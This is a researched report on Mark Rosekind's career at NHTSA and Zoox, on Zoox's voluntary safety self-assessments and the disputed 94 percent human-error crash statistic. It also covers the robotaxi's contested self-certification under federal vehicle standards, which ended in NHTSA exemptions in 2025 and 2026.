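# Mark Rosekind at Zoox: safety self-assessment, federal certification and the call for public safety metrics

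## Who is Mark Rosekind, and which rules did Zoox's robotaxi face?

Mark Rosekind is an American psychologist and transport safety specialist. From 2014 to 2017 he headed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards. He then worked until 2022 as chief safety innovation officer of Zoox, a Californian company that develops driverless taxis. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, but US vehicle standards were developed with human drivers in mind. Under US law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet those standards, and developers of automated vehicles largely choose how much to publish about their safety. Rosekind knew both arrangements from his time in government, and the practice of publishing safety self-assessments began with an NHTSA policy.

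### From sleep research to Zoox

Rosekind started out in sleep research. He earned a doctorate at Yale, did research at Brown and Stanford, and later ran NASA's Fatigue Countermeasures Program, which looked for ways to keep pilots and astronauts alert. In Siemens' *Zoox's Journey to Safety with Mark R. Rosekind*, a podcast interview from his time at Zoox, he recalled a study in which he gave pilots naps in the cockpit. He said crews were falling asleep anyway, two or three people at a time, even while landing a 747. He also gave his father's death as a reason for his career. His father, a San Francisco motorcycle policeman, was killed during a chase when a driver ran a red light and hit him.

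In 2010 he joined the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major crashes in every mode of transport, finds a probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. NHTSA deals with road vehicles and can write and enforce binding rules. Rosekind was one of five NTSB board members and, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's profile *Mark R. Rosekind, Ph.D*, went to the scene of seven major accidents. As head of NHTSA, he ran an agency that by his account had barely 650 people for the entire country. The largest product safety recall in US history, over Takata's air bag inflators, happened during his term.

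The first federal policy on automated vehicles did the same. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) begins its case for the technology with the estimate that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or error". That estimate counts only the mistakes people make, and a machine may add mistakes of its own. Rosekind conceded in the Siemens interview that the industry still had to prove the benefits it talked about.

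Zoox announced Rosekind's appointment in April 2017. He was to lead the company's efforts to develop, test and deploy autonomous vehicles safely, according to the announcement in AutoConnectedCar's *Gadzooks, Rosekind Hired by Zoox*. He explained the word "innovation" in his title by saying, as he had since his time as administrator, that safety needs as much invention as the technology does.

Rosekind was one of several officials who had left NHTSA for the industry, Reuters reported in *This Secretive Self-Driving Car Startup Has Hired Obama's Top Safety Regulator* (2017). The agency's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, whose résumé described him as the principal author of the automated vehicles policy, had gone to General Motors in January. Alphabet had hired several former top officials as consultants or for its Waymo unit, and an earlier chief counsel had joined the electric car start-up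 Faraday Future. Reuters took the hirings as a sign of how much regulation would matter to the new business and quoted nobody who objected. Anthony Foxx, who had been Secretary of Transportation while Rosekind ran NHTSA, praised the appointment in Zoox's announcement.

Such moves usually raise the concern that an official may treat a future employer leniently, or may later use inside knowledge of the agency to help it. Reuters reported no evidence of either in Rosekind's case. Zoox kept recruiting from NHTSA after he left. *Key US auto safety official resigns to join Zoox* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that Stephen Ridella, the head of the agency's defects investigation office, left to join the company in June 2023.

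Rosekind's exact departure date from Zoox is unclear. The AASM profile lists his time there as 2017 to 2022, without months. The latest dated evidence of him in the post is a February 2022 article in which Automotive World (2022) called him Zoox's chief safety innovation officer. No known source establishes whether he was still there in July 2022, when Zoox certified its robotaxi as compliant with federal standards. The public evidence therefore supports attributing that decision to the company, but not crediting or blaming Rosekind for it.

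### The company and its vehicle

Tim Kentley-Klay and Jesse Levinson founded Zoox in 2014. When the board removed Kentley-Klay as chief executive, Business Insider noted that he had had no previous experience in cars or artificial intelligence. His successor, Aicha Evans, came from the chip maker Intel and took over a company that, according to IndustryWeek, had raised more than $750 million and employed over 700 people. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020, and the company showed its robotaxi to the public that December.

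Zoox set out to build the vehicle, the driving software and the ride service together. It also fits ordinary cars with sensors for testing. The robotaxi is electric, drives equally well in either direction and seats its passengers face to face. Rosekind told Siemens that the company also made its own maps and simulation software, partly with people from the games industry.

This choice added to Zoox's legal obligations. A developer that adds sensors and computers to an existing model starts with a car that its manufacturer has already certified. Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch, so it was responsible for meeting every federal standard itself, including those written for vehicles with a driver's seat.

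### What federal law checks

Those standards are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), binding rules on a vehicle's equipment, such as brakes and lights, and on how well it protects people in a crash. With limited exceptions, Title 49 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to manufacture for sale, or to sell, a vehicle that does not comply.

No federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. Under section 30115 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle complies and fixes a permanent label to it. A company may not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. Under this system of self-certification, NHTSA can later investigate whether a vehicle complies and can require a recall. It can also act against a safety defect that no standard covers, including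 one in driving software.

The federal rules do not include a driving test. NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states license human drivers, and NHTSA kept that division for automated vehicles in its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The Department of Transportation also "strongly" encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving to the department alone, although it had no standard for how well the software drives. Even an honest manufacturer's certification of a robotaxi would therefore give the public no information about how the vehicle behaves at a junction.

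According to the 2016 policy, no specific federal legal barrier prevents the sale of a vehicle, however automated, if it complies with the FMVSS "and maintains a conventional vehicle design". Zoox's robotaxi did not fit that description. A rule that requires a brake pedal, for instance, makes little sense for a vehicle that no human can drive, yet the department proposed dropping the requirement for such vehicles only in June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). In other areas the rules required too little. Rosekind pointed out to Siemens that crash requirements are strictest for front seats that face forward, and that no regulation specified how well a vehicle should protect people who sit facing one another.

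### Permission to depart from the standards

A company whose vehicle does not meet every standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Two kinds matter for Zoox.

Section 30114 lets the Secretary of Transportation exempt a vehicle for non-commercial research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display, on whatever terms the Secretary decides are necessary. It sets no limit on the number of vehicles for these purposes and no test of equal safety, so the restrictions depend almost entirely on those terms. For years NHTSA's exemption programme for automated vehicles took only foreign-built ones, so a vehicle made in California was not eligible in July 2022. The agency opened the programme to American manufacturers in April 2025 and gave Zoox the first such exemption that August (NHTSA, 2025).

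For a company that wants to sell its vehicles or charge for rides, the route is section 30113, which NHTSA applies through a regulation known as Part 555. The applicant must fit at least one of four grounds in the U.S. Code (2018):

- compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply
- the exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard
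- the exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without lowering its safety unreasonably
- compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of vehicles without an exemption

The last of these is the natural choice for a robotaxi, since a manufacturer can make up for a missing part with better protection elsewhere. NHTSA must also publish the application, let the public comment, and find that the exemption serves the public interest. Except in hardship cases, which have other limits, a manufacturer may put at most 2,500 exempted vehicles into commercial use in any twelve months, and the exemption lasts two years before it needs renewal. One grant therefore covers no more than 5,000 vehicles, enough for a taxi service in a few cities but far from mass production.

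In its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, issued in 2026, NHTSA requires applicants to submit a detailed analysis of how their vehicle differs from a compliant one, with test results that show where it falls short. For automated vehicles, it also suggests, but does not require, that applicants describe their safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use) and the metrics and thresholds they use to judge it. Most of the application goes into a public docket, although a company can ask NHTSA to keep business secrets out. NHTSA can start with narrow operating conditions and widen them step by step as the software develops.

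So a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicle avoids having to argue publicly for its overall safety and wait for an answer, as it would if it sought a commercial exemption. General Motors sought a temporary exemption for the Origin, a driverless vehicle it was developing with its subsidiary Cruise, and NHTSA (2022) published the petition in July 2022, the month of Zoox's certification. Zoox got permission for limited commercial service in July 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

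### Where the safety self-assessment came from

There was no federal driving standard for automated systems, so in the 2016 policy NHTSA asked each developer for a "Safety Assessment" letter on every system it meant to put on public roads. The letter would cover fifteen areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, ethics, testing methods and the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive). For each area, the company would tick a box to show that it met the guidance, that it did not, or that the guidance did not apply. A named company official would sign and date each answer.

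NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before road tests of a new feature began, and a new one after any significant update. The letter was voluntary, but the agency wrote that it might make the reporting mandatory later. NHTSA also asked companies to plan how they would share crash and incident data with one another, and to record near misses in which their systems avoided a crash, so that the industry could develop new safety metrics. Rosekind later argued for open safety data again at Zoox.

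The letter could not take effect until NHTSA had finished a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act. In September 2017, after Rosekind had left and under a new Secretary, Elaine Chao, the department replaced the whole policy. The new guidance had twelve safety elements:

- system safety
- operational design domain
- detection of objects and events, and the response to them
- fallback to a safe state when something fails
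- validation methods
- the interface between human and machine
- cybersecurity
- crash protection
- behaviour after a crash
- data recording
- consumer education and training
- compliance with federal, state and local law

The voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA), which a company publishes for consumers and states to read, replaced the letter. Privacy, ethics, and registration and certification were no longer on the list of elements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, a comment from a free-market advocacy group, welcomed their removal. It argued that privacy was a matter for the Federal Trade Commission, that registration and certification were matters for the states, and that nobody agreed on the ethics. Those are fair arguments about scope, but they don't address the larger change, which was that a company could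 now state only that it had considered an element or that the element did not apply. The VSSA dropped the "does not meet" box, the official's signature and the four months' notice. It also shortened "data recording and sharing" to "data recording".

NHTSA acknowledged that no mechanism could compel a company to publish a VSSA and that no federal body would approve one. It described the document as a chance for companies "to showcase their approach to safety" without giving away proprietary information. The agency does not seem to have been asking for evidence that could embarrass the company. The practice did not become universal. In *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), its request to renew the scheme, NHTSA expected four responses, while the previous approval had allowed for twenty.

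Rosekind had helped design the kind of disclosure that Zoox later made. But Zoox published its self-assessments, in 2018 and 2021, under terms set by his successors, who asked companies to disclose less.

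## What did Zoox's safety self-assessments say, and what did they leave out?

Zoox sent NHTSA its first voluntary safety self-assessment in December 2018, with Rosekind as a co-author. At the time, the company planned to open a robotaxi service in 2020, and Rosekind said an updated report nearer the launch would give more detail, according to Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Startup Zoox Inc. Sends Safety Report to Regulator* (2018). The update came in June 2021, when Zoox still had no launch date. It explained much about how Zoox had built the robotaxi but included almost no information on how safely it drove.

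### From converted Toyotas to the robotaxi

Zoox (2021) wrote in its second report that the first had set out the company's safety philosophy and dealt mostly with its test fleet of hybrid Toyota Highlanders. Zoox's vehicles use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to get overlapping views in every direction. The software locates the vehicle on a map, detects other road users, predicts what they will do, plans a path and follows it.

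Zoox tested this system in stages, starting with simulation and a laboratory rig called LabBot, which joined the software to real hardware. It then moved to closed tracks and private roads, and finally to public roads. Human operators oversaw all the tests. Rosekind later told Siemens that simulation let Zoox run thousands of variations on one scenario, which might take billions of miles of driving to encounter. He added that road tests had to confirm the simulations, and he hoped the industry would one day work out how many simulated runs were equivalent to a given number of road miles. Without that figure, or the criteria for passing each stage, outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were to pass.

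The 2021 report describes nine features of the purpose-built vehicle. Zoox promised further reports on the driving software, collision avoidance, external lights and sounds, the detection of emergency vehicles, and the safety of its operations. It does not appear to have published a third volume in the series.

### "Prevent and Protect"

Zoox called its strategy "Prevent and Protect", meaning that it aimed to prevent crashes where possible and protect people inside and outside the vehicle when one happened anyway. Rosekind argued that the car industry had spent a century on what he called reactive safety, waiting for crashes, injuries and deaths before looking for a solution, whereas a proactive company looks for the risks beforehand. In his letter at the front of the 2021 report, he put US road deaths in 2020 at 38,680.

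His model was aviation. He told Siemens that airlines do not compete on safety, whereas carmakers sell it through star ratings. He also said that US commercial aviation had gone twelve years without a death, but an engine failure killed a Southwest Airlines passenger in the spring of 2018, as WIRED noted that year in *Zoox’s Maddening Struggle to Make Robo-Cars Safe*. Aviation's record was still remarkable, partly because airlines and aircraft designers share their mistakes through an outside contractor, according to the same article.

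Rosekind also overstated the contrast with cars. Federal standards cover brakes and lights, which prevent crashes. One of his favourite examples from his time at NHTSA was also preventive. In 2015 the agency challenged carmakers to make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022, and twenty agreed. He said those twenty made 99 percent of new cars.

Preventing crashes in a driverless vehicle depends most on the software that decides where to go and when to brake. The 2021 report's coverage of crash prevention focuses mainly on the chassis and backup systems, and Zoox left discussion of the software for later.

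### How the robotaxi works

Zoox began with control of the vehicle's movement. Each wheel has its own brake control and suspension, and the suspension can change the ride height and spring stiffness. This improves the tyres' grip and distributes the weight better, so the vehicle can stop in a shorter distance.

All four wheels also steer, so the robotaxi can adjust its position in the lane separately from the direction it points in. A car that steers only with its front wheels has to compromise between the two. Zoox wrote that the vehicle stays within a few centimetres of its planned path even on curves at speed. Rosekind told Siemens that, on a street with parked cars and children playing nearby, it could move six inches or a foot to the left and slow down early, which would give it more time if a child ran out. Because it has no fixed front or back, it never needs a three-point turn, and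 its lights switch between white and red to match its direction.

Zoox aimed for safety-critical systems with no single point of failure, meaning no one part whose loss would make the vehicle unsafe. The vehicle has a motor at each end, and if the steering fails at one end, the other end can steer alone. Either of two electronic units can control the brakes by itself, and a separate parking brake offers a third way to stop. Two high-voltage batteries under the seats work in parallel. If both fail, a pair of 12-volt packs lets the vehicle pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors.

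A "robot monitor" checks all these systems for faults. If a sensor is dirty or damaged, the monitor can try to clean it, restrict the vehicle to one direction of travel, or make it slow down or stop. The monitor runs on more than one computer, including two that constantly check each other and can each coordinate the steering and speed alone.

The other features protect passengers in a crash. Ordinary cars give the most protection to the front seats, where people sit most often. In a symmetrical vehicle, each seat is equally likely to be occupied, so Zoox wanted equal protection for all four. The vehicle has no steering wheel or dashboard to hold airbags, so the frontal airbags drop from the ceiling. A horseshoe-shaped curtain airbag gives the frontal airbags a firm surface to rest against, while others protect passengers from the side and from debris behind the headrest. A control unit determines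 the direction and severity of the impact, which airbags to fire, and in what order.

The vehicle will not set off until everyone has buckled up. A sensor in the seat detects the passenger, a switch in the buckle registers whether the belt is fastened, and an infrared camera checks that the passenger has not put the chest strap behind their back. If the driving system predicts a collision, the belts tighten before impact.

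### When a battery and a motor fail together

Zoox wired the vehicle's two batteries and two motors so that either battery can power either motor. If the front battery and the rear motor both fail during a ride, the faulty battery disconnects itself, the rear battery powers the front motor, and the vehicle keeps moving. If each battery could power only the motor at its own end, the same failures would strand the vehicle because the front motor would have no power.

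Engineers call such a system fail-operational because it keeps working after a fault. A fail-safe system only has to prevent the fault from causing harm, for instance by stopping the vehicle. The difference matters in traffic, where a stopped vehicle can be a hazard and a robotaxi has no driver to move it. Zoox said it aspired to fail-operational design "as much as possible", but the robotaxi could not keep driving if both motors failed.

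Backups also work much better against independent faults than against shared ones. If two parts each fail on one trip in 10,000 and the failures are unconnected, both fail together on one trip in 100 million. If a flood or a common software error also disables both on one trip in a million, double failures become about a hundred times as frequent. These numbers are only an illustration, since Zoox published no failure rates. Spare hardware also cannot correct a bad decision by software that is running normally. In 2025, for example, an overconfident prediction of another vehicle's behaviour led Zoox to issue a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025).

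### A hundred innovations and five stars

Zoox wrote that the robotaxi had more than 100 safety innovations that conventional cars lack. It defined a safety innovation as a novel feature "intended" to prevent crashes or protect people, so a feature counts whether or not it has ever done either. The total also depends on how features are grouped, since Zoox said the nine innovations in the report contain over 30 novel features. It did not list the other innovations.

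Rosekind had warned against this sort of reasoning three years earlier, when he told WIRED that a company might think it was fine because it had ticked some box, without knowing whether that made the vehicle or the public any safer.

Zoox was more specific about crash protection. It said it intended to give every occupant the equivalent of five stars, the top rating in NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which crash-tests a selection of new models each year. Zoox applied the programme's metrics to each of its vehicle's four seats, and in the spring of 2022 Rosekind told Siemens that crash tests were under way. The aim was worthwhile, but the company chose the standard, did the evaluation itself and left the measurements out of its report.

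Others soon described the aim as already achieved. In *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety*, a summary of the 2021 report, Axios wrote that riders "are equally protected". GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, later said the vehicle offered "five-star equivalent protection for all four riders".

### The missing evidence

The 2021 report contains no crash rates, no test results and no threshold the vehicle had to meet before Zoox would let it carry the public. The table lists the report's main claims beside the evidence that would let an outsider check them.

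| Claim in the 2021 report | What Zoox offered in support | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter stopping distances | A description of the brakes and suspension | Distances from stated speeds, beside those of a comparable car |
| Steering accurate to a few centimetres | A description of four-wheel steering | Speeds, road surfaces and number of trials |
| Five-star protection in every seat | The aim, and the choice of metrics | Crash-test measurements for each seat |
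| No single point of failure | The layout of the backups | Failure rates, including faults that disable both copies |
| Thousands of lives saved | The share of crashes due to human error | Crashes and injuries per mile, beside those of human drivers |

The report also omits cybersecurity and data recording, two of the twelve elements in NHTSA's guidance, although Zoox presented it as a continuation of the first volume, not a complete assessment. It mentions Zoox's operational design domain without giving the speeds, streets or weather. It does not state whether the vehicle met the FMVSS, a question that became contentious after Zoox certified the vehicle in 2022.

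When the report came out, Hawkins noted in *How to build a driverless vehicle that doesn't make you barf* that self-assessments generally omitted fleet size, miles driven and the rate of disengagements, in which the software forces a safety driver to take over. Waymo had recently published an account of more than six million miles of driving, including dozens of crashes and near misses, so the voluntary system did not prevent companies from disclosing such data. Rosekind told Hawkins that Zoox intended to be equally open and would release crash data soon. In August 2026, Zoox first published its method for deciding whether software meets the threshold for release, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026).

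### Does human error cause 94 percent of crashes?

Instead of its own safety record, Zoox cited a statistic about human error that NHTSA had used in its 2016 policy. Rosekind wrote in his letter that, according to NHTSA data, human choice or error causes 94 percent of crashes. Elsewhere in the report, Zoox applied the figure to "all U.S. crashes" and wrote that removing these mistakes would save thousands of lives.

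The figure comes from a survey that NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises. Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. It was often the last failure in a longer chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in about 2 percent and to the environment, such as a slippery road, in about 2 percent. In the rest, it was unknown. Among the drivers' errors, 41 percent were failures to notice something and 33 percent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast. Another 7 percent were in a group where the most common reason was sleep, which Rosekind used to study.

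NHTSA, which Rosekind was then running, warned in the same February 2015 document that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. It also acknowledged that investigators had judged the vehicles mainly from the outside, so they may have missed mechanical faults.

A case from the survey, which Mueller (2021) included in a presentation, shows how much a single critical reason leaves out. A driver went off the left side of a wet road. She was travelling too fast for the conditions, there was standing water, and her rear tyres had no tread left. The investigators gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed the speed and the water as associated factors. The crash therefore belongs to the 2 percent assigned to vehicles, although a slower driver might have avoided it. Similarly, a crash assigned to a driver's mistake may also have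 involved a bad road or a worn tyre.

The evidence does support a more modest claim, that human error causes some 90 percent of crashes "at least in part". Smith (2013) collected earlier research behind this claim in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*. He thought the claim was a fine starting point for discussing automation but a bad conclusion, partly because automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer.

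Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, where Rosekind had once been a board member, objected to the 94 percent figure in January 2022. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she called it "dangerous" that NHTSA was still using the figure on its website to promote automated vehicles. In Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she said that citing the number excused everyone else who shapes a crash, from road designers to regulators. She also complained that companies developing automated vehicles had used it to suggest that their cars would simply fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure within days of her first comments.

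Her objection is about responsibility. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers finance, had already studied how many of these crashes automation would prevent. In IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), Mueller and her colleagues re-examined more than 5,000 cases from the same survey. They assumed that every vehicle on the road drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but otherwise took the same risks as people. Such vehicles would avoid the 23 percent of crashes that came from perception errors alone and the 10 percent that involved a driver who was drunk, ill or asleep. The other two-thirds might still happen unless developers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

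Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, replied that the institute was wrong to assume vehicles could prevent only those two kinds of crash. The group estimated that about 72 percent of crashes were avoidable, according to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020), but even that was well short of 94 percent. The reply seems partly right, since a developer can program a car never to speed. But the benefit then depends on how a particular company's vehicle behaves, which can't be determined from a survey of human drivers.

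Rosekind defended the 94 percent figure a few weeks after NHTSA dropped it. He told Siemens that people were "screaming about this statistic", but that the last cause in 94 percent of crashes was still a human choice or error. That description is closer to what NHTSA measured than the wording in Zoox's report. He also has a fair point that preventing the human error can prevent a crash, whatever else contributed to it, provided that the software makes no error of its own. In the same interview, he praised the Swedish approach of designing roads and setting speeds so that such errors do not kill anyone.

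In 2018 people at Zoox liked the idea of turning the 94 percent figure into a test, in which a company would have to show that its system could eliminate that share of crashes. Such a test would at least have given the public something to check, but the 2021 report contains no result from one.

### Marketing copy, or a start on disclosure?

Critics had been complaining about safety self-assessments for most of a year by the time Zoox published its first report. In January 2018, Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* described Waymo's, the only one published at the time, as more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety analysis. That October, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained of "glossy marketing brochures" in place of information the public could use to judge performance, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds will allow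 self driving cars to keep safety performance secret* (2018).

Some people in the industry agreed, including Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran the driverless truck company Starsky Robotics and called the documents "marketing copy" in the 2018 WIRED article. Starsky then published its own self-assessment. NHTSA's *US Department of Transportation recognizes companies publicly releasing AV safety self-assessments* lists Starsky and Zoox among the companies the government praised.

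NHTSA asked companies for little detail. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* gave examples of the "summary information" they might provide. NHTSA said the scheme was meant to show that companies were considering safety and talking to the Department of Transportation, to encourage the industry to set its own safety norms, and to build public trust through transparent testing. There was a reasonable case for starting this way. In 2018 nobody, including Rosekind, knew how to test whether an automated vehicle was safe enough, and a compulsory form might have locked in the wrong questions. Zoox's account of its batteries and motors is also more informative than an advertisement, since an engineer can use it to look for weaknesses in the design.

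The argument is weaker for trust and shared norms. People can't easily compare companies that each choose their own topics, and a company with poor results can leave them out. Published reports can also go offline. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index still lists Zoox, but the agency has removed broken links to nine other companies' reports, including Uber's and Starsky's.

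## Did the robotaxi meet federal vehicle standards?

Zoox announced in July 2022 that its robotaxi met every applicable federal motor vehicle safety standard. NHTSA examined that claim for almost three years, and its inspectors found several apparent violations, but the agency never made a final ruling. In August 2025 it gave Zoox an exemption to run the vehicles as a demonstration. A second exemption, granted in July 2026, allows Zoox to charge for rides.

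### What Zoox asked of Congress

In January 2018, Tim Kentley-Klay, then Zoox's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company was designing a vehicle from scratch without traditional controls (Kentley-Klay, 2018, *Driving Automotive Innovation and Federal Policies*). He supported two bills, the AV START Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, because they put federal authority over automated vehicles above state law and did not favour any one technology. He also asked the government to hold off on new standards until developers had gathered enough data to work out best practices.

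Rosekind's written testimony did not mention exemptions or ask for changes to the existing FMVSS. His request to wait for data before writing new standards was reasonable, but it left the old ones in force, and those assumed a human driver. Neither bill became law. Zoox could therefore seek an exemption, wait for new rules, or argue that its vehicle already complied.

### The certification and the Special Order

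Zoox chose to argue that its robotaxi met the federal standards. It certified the vehicle on 30 June 2022 and attached the compliance label that day. It had told NHTSA in the spring that it planned to do this, and had invited officials to its base in Foster City, California, to see the robotaxi.

On 6 September NHTSA sent Zoox a Special Order, a demand for information that a company must answer under oath. The agency asked twenty questions in its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* and warned that it could fine Zoox up to $24,423 a day, to a maximum of about $122 million, if the company did not answer fully and truthfully.

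Many of NHTSA's questions were about parts that only a human driver would use. Federal rules define the driver as the person sitting directly behind the steering control, so NHTSA asked whether the robotaxi had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. It asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front, since the vehicle drives in both directions. It also asked about rear-view mirrors and about turn signals that cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns.

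NHTSA also asked about windscreen wipers. Zoox had written on Twitter that cars need wipers so that rain doesn't block the view, but "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue". FMVSS No. 104 requires a power-driven wiping system on "each vehicle". NHTSA asked whether the robotaxi had one and, if so, for a photograph. Two months later Zoox told the agency that it had classified the robotaxi as a passenger car for certification.

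### A brake pedal with nobody to press it

The brake pedal is the clearest example of the disagreement. FMVSS No. 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, has a clause that requires a foot control. NHTSA said in a December 2020 notice that a manufacturer could not certify that a vehicle without a brake pedal met this clause. Zoox disagreed in a public comment the following month, so it knew the agency's position when it certified the vehicle eighteen months later.

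Zoox relied on the same notice in its defence. NHTSA had written there that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may certify a vehicle even if the agency cannot carry out its own test on it. Suppose a test requires a technician to press the brake pedal and then measures how far the car travels before it stops. The maker of a vehicle without a pedal can trigger the brakes electronically and measure the same distance, and the vehicle may well stop within the limit. But a vehicle without a pedal cannot meet a clause that requires one, whatever test is used.

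In its reply of 7 November 2022, Zoox (2022) argued that such clauses should be read by their purpose. The company wrote that Congress had defined a safety standard as a minimum level of performance, and that NHTSA was supposed to avoid dictating a particular design. Zoox had therefore looked at why each requirement existed and whether its vehicle met the same safety need. On this reading, wipers exist to let a driver see the road, so a vehicle whose sensors stay clear in the rain meets that need.

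The company also cited cases in which NHTSA had read old wording flexibly. In 1999 the agency accepted a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted automatically, although a literal reading of FMVSS No. 102 would have ruled it out. In 2016 it decided that the words "service brake to be depressed" in another standard did not require a driver's foot, so the vehicle could apply the brake itself. The 2016 case is close to Zoox's, but NHTSA made the interpretation in both cases, whereas Zoox relied on its own interpretation, which the agency had already rejected for the brake pedal.

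Zoox said it could test against twenty of the applicable standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written, and against four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it said it had developed its own procedures for applying the vehicle's controls and left the rest of NHTSA's test unchanged. It also said it had hired many of the same testing firms that NHTSA uses. This is a more substantial basis for certification than the term "self-certification" might suggest, and most of the testing seems to have been conventional.

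However, the public version of Zoox's reply to NHTSA is missing the answers that mattered most. Zoox asked the agency to keep confidential business information secret, and long passages are blank where the company explained how it had decided which standards applied. Outsiders can read the general legal argument but can't see how Zoox applied it to the wipers, the mirrors or the pedal.

### What the inspectors found

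NHTSA was not satisfied, and on 3 March 2023 it opened an audit query, an investigation of the process and technical data behind the certification. It wrote in the opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2023), that it would consider how far Zoox had relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on decisions that certain standards did not apply to such an unusual vehicle. Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, responded that the company's tests had "met or exceeded" the applicable federal performance requirements, according to FX Empire.

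Inspectors later examined two of the vehicles in person, and NHTSA sent Zoox a report in December 2024. The report was not public at the time, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) revealed the following March that it documented "apparent noncompliances" with eight safety rules and that the vehicles lacked equipment including a brake pedal and rear-view mirrors. Zoox later sought exemptions from parts of eight standards, probably the same ones.

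The word "apparent" is important because an inspection report is not a final decision, and Zoox sent NHTSA a response. The robotaxi visibly has no brake pedal, and the disagreement was over whether the law required one.

In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking an available exemption. The description seems fair, since General Motors had petitioned for an exemption for its driverless Origin, and NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for research and demonstrations between 2016 and 2024. In Zoox's defence, the simpler demonstration exemption was not yet open to American-built vehicles, so the company would have had to apply for the slower commercial one.

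NHTSA had the stronger legal case, at least on the pedal. It had published its interpretation before Zoox certified the vehicle, and manufacturers would have little need for exemptions if each could drop a requirement whenever it judged the purpose met. Zoox's engineering argument was better than its legal one. NHTSA later proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles like Zoox's, which suggests that the missing pedal did not make them dangerous.

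### Rosekind's part

While at Zoox, Rosekind said publicly that its vehicle would "meet or exceed" federal requirements. The company's dispute with NHTSA over the pedal began during his time there, as did most of its compliance testing, which followed the vehicle's unveiling in December 2020. No known source shows that he wrote the comment of January 2021, chose self-certification over an exemption, or approved the certificate. Zoox attributed the work to "a team of safety professionals" without naming them. Nalevanko signed the reply to the Special Order and declared it correct under penalty of perjury. Rosekind's name does not appear in the public version.

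### The settlement of 2025

On 5 June 2025, Zoox applied for an exemption "in order to resolve this matter". Its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) still maintained that the company had certified the vehicles in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. Zoox acknowledged that NHTSA read the standards as requiring hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. But it said NHTSA had already accepted that a vehicle need not have a driver's seat or certain manual controls, which could make the remaining requirements ambiguous. Zoox expected to keep its robotaxis on public roads while it waited for a decision.

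NHTSA (2025) granted the request on 4 August, for one year. The main operating conditions were:

- Zoox could not earn revenue from fares.
- The vehicles could use only approved roads, with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas.
- They could not drive in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 mph.
- No more than 50 could operate at once until Zoox had reported on a full month of service and met with the agency.
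- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over.

Zoox had to notify NHTSA of any crash or injury within one business day. It had five days to report other risky events, such as a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Every month it had to report each vehicle's mileage and list hard braking, system failures, lost connections and unplanned help from remote staff. The agency could use these figures to calculate how often such events happened per mile. The published conditions did not require Zoox to share the figures with the public.

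NHTSA also ordered Zoox to cover or remove every statement on the vehicles that they complied with all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Zoox had to replace these statements with warnings to passengers, both inside and outside the vehicle, that it was exempt from some of the standards.

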